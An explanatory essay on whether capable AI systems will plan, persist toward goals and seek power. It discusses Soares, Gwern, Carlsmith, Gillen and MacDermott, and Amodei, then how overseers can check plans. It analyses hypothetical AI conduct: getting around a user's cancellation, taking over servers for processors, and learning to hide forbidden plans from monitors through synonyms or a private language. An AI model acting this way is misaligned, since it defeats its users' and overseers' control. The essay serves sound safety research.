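Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argued in 2023 that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same fact. Long tasks run into unforeseen obstacles. To finish anyway, a system has to notice that it is off course and find another way to its target. If it does this reliably, an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it wants to reach the target. Soares calls this wanting in the behaviourist sense, and makes no claim about feelings.

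The closed bridge is an obstacle of this kind. A route-finder that produces a new route after every wrong turn counts as wanting, in Soares's sense, to get the commuter to work. But it drops the destination as soon as she cancels it, and it has never chosen a destination itself. So a system can keep steering back to a target without having chosen that target or resisting its removal.

A defender of Soares could reply that a cancellation is also an obstacle to finishing a task. A system rewarded in training only for finishing might learn to get around a cancellation just as it gets around a closed bridge. That would depend on whether training included cancellations and rewarded the system for accepting them. Soares's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a system to persist at assigned tasks, but a weaker reason to expect it to choose its own.

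Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if tool AIs are possible, agents will replace them. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. An agent can also save time by acting without human review. If review takes half the time of a financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Agents can also choose what to learn from. A route-finder that could send a few cars down an untried road would learn how long that road takes, while a tool has to wait for someone to try it.

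The economic argument has held up well. The commuter mainly wants to be at work, and she would probably pay more for a car that drove her there than for good directions. The argument about intelligence depends on a very broad idea of action. Branwen counts a network's choice of which part of an image to process as an action, and a system could make many such choices without pursuing anything in the outside world. Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents to gain an advantage, and he thought the right response would be security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones.

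The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems with advanced capabilities, an understanding of how gaining power would affect the world, and "agentic planning", which means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The route-finder doesn't meet the planning condition because it executes nothing. A self-driving car that followed its routes would, even though the commuter chose the destination. The condition therefore covers systems with assigned goals. Whether such a system would also seek power against its users' wishes is a further step in Carlsmith's argument. He expected people to build agentic planners mainly because they would be useful, but thought agentic planning might also arise as a by-product of other training.

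### Planning with a limited set of means

A system might plan and act towards a goal but consider only some of the ways to reach it. Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debate this possibility in a published but unfinished dialogue. MacDermott, a co-author of Bengio's, imagines an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning research project, setting subgoals, testing ideas and revising its plans. It has general knowledge, including how to break into a server and take over more processors, but it never considers doing so, because it has learned to achieve things by combining the methods that researchers normally use. A common name for this restricted planning is context-dependent consequentialism, where a consequentialist is a system that chooses actions by their results.

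The commuter seems to plan this way. She knows boats are moored by the closed bridge, and stealing one might be quicker than waiting for the ferry, but the idea never came up for her to weigh and reject.

Gillen doubts that such limits would last in a capable AI. Research constantly requires a system to notice that it lacks something, look for a way to get it, and continue. After practising this in thousands of situations, the system would probably do the same when it ran short of processors. He claims that any genuinely new six-month project has more than ten parts that are further from the training data than taking over a server would be. MacDermott said he could not refute this, but argued that knowledge in a language model can be easy to reach from one direction and hard from another. For example, a model may name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given only her name.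 Gillen replied that methods for finding missing knowledge would be more general than the knowledge itself.

In AlphaZero's search, the network's first guess P determines which moves the search considers, so a move with a very low P is much like an option that never comes up. If P is 0.001 and c is 1, an untried move gets an exploration bonus of 0.001 × √400 = 0.02 after 400 rounds. After a million rounds, the bonus is 1, as large as the value of a guaranteed win. An option that the system habitually ignores in short searches can therefore come up in a long one. Language models don't use this formula, but the comparison suggests that tests on short tasks may be poor evidence of how a system will behave on long ones. A limit on what a system considers would be safer if the system also judged the forbidden option to be bad when it did come up.

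Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that people who predict inevitable disaster treat a vague argument about incentives as proof. In his view, they assume that an AI will pursue a single, narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found its models to be much more psychologically complex. He still considers power-seeking a real risk, in a more moderate form.

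Some of Amodei's critics answer that present models are too weak to test the argument. They think a system that didn't tend to seek power wouldn't be powerful enough for the most ambitious tasks, and that even if it were, someone else could build a stronger system that did seek power. A defender of Amodei's position replied that training can shape a programming agent to write code without making it maximise the probability that the code gets written. The agent might understand an argument for taking over the world and, like most people, not be moved to act on it.

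Amodei is right that single-mindedness is an assumption and doesn't follow from intelligence. His critics make their claim hard to test if they count every system that doesn't seek power as too weak. But evidence about the character of present models can't show what much longer training on results would do, and a complicated mind isn't necessarily safe, since some people seize power even though their motives are complicated.

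### What an overseer can examine

How well people can oversee a planning system depends partly on where the planning happens. Engineers can read a designed planner's stated objective before they run the planner. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting how far ahead an agent can plan as one way to make it less dangerous, and in a designed planner that limit can be a single number. But if the machine learns part of its objective, as in LeCun's design, engineers could approve the stated part and still be surprised by what it does.

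If a system writes down its plan, people or a guardrail can check the whole plan before the system acts. This is useful because small risks add up. Suppose a guardrail allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance. The guardrail would allow every action, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 9.5%. A guardrail that checked the whole plan could reject it.

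However, the text may not match what the system computes, as with the maze networks, or what it later does. Developers can also make the text less informative by training on it. MacDermott imagines training a model to solve hard problems without using the letter "g" in its reasoning. He expects that it would partly work around the rule, for example by using synonyms, and might develop a private language. If developers penalised a model for writing about forbidden plans, it might similarly learn to describe those plans in other words.

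A latent plan leaves no text to read, so overseers need interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. Researchers have read and altered the Sokoban network's routes, but they knew the rules of the puzzle and what a route would look like. Overseers of an AGI might have to recognise a plan without knowing its purpose. Their task would be easier if the AGI were a standard transformer and not a recurrent network, because any long search would leave text or other records to examine.
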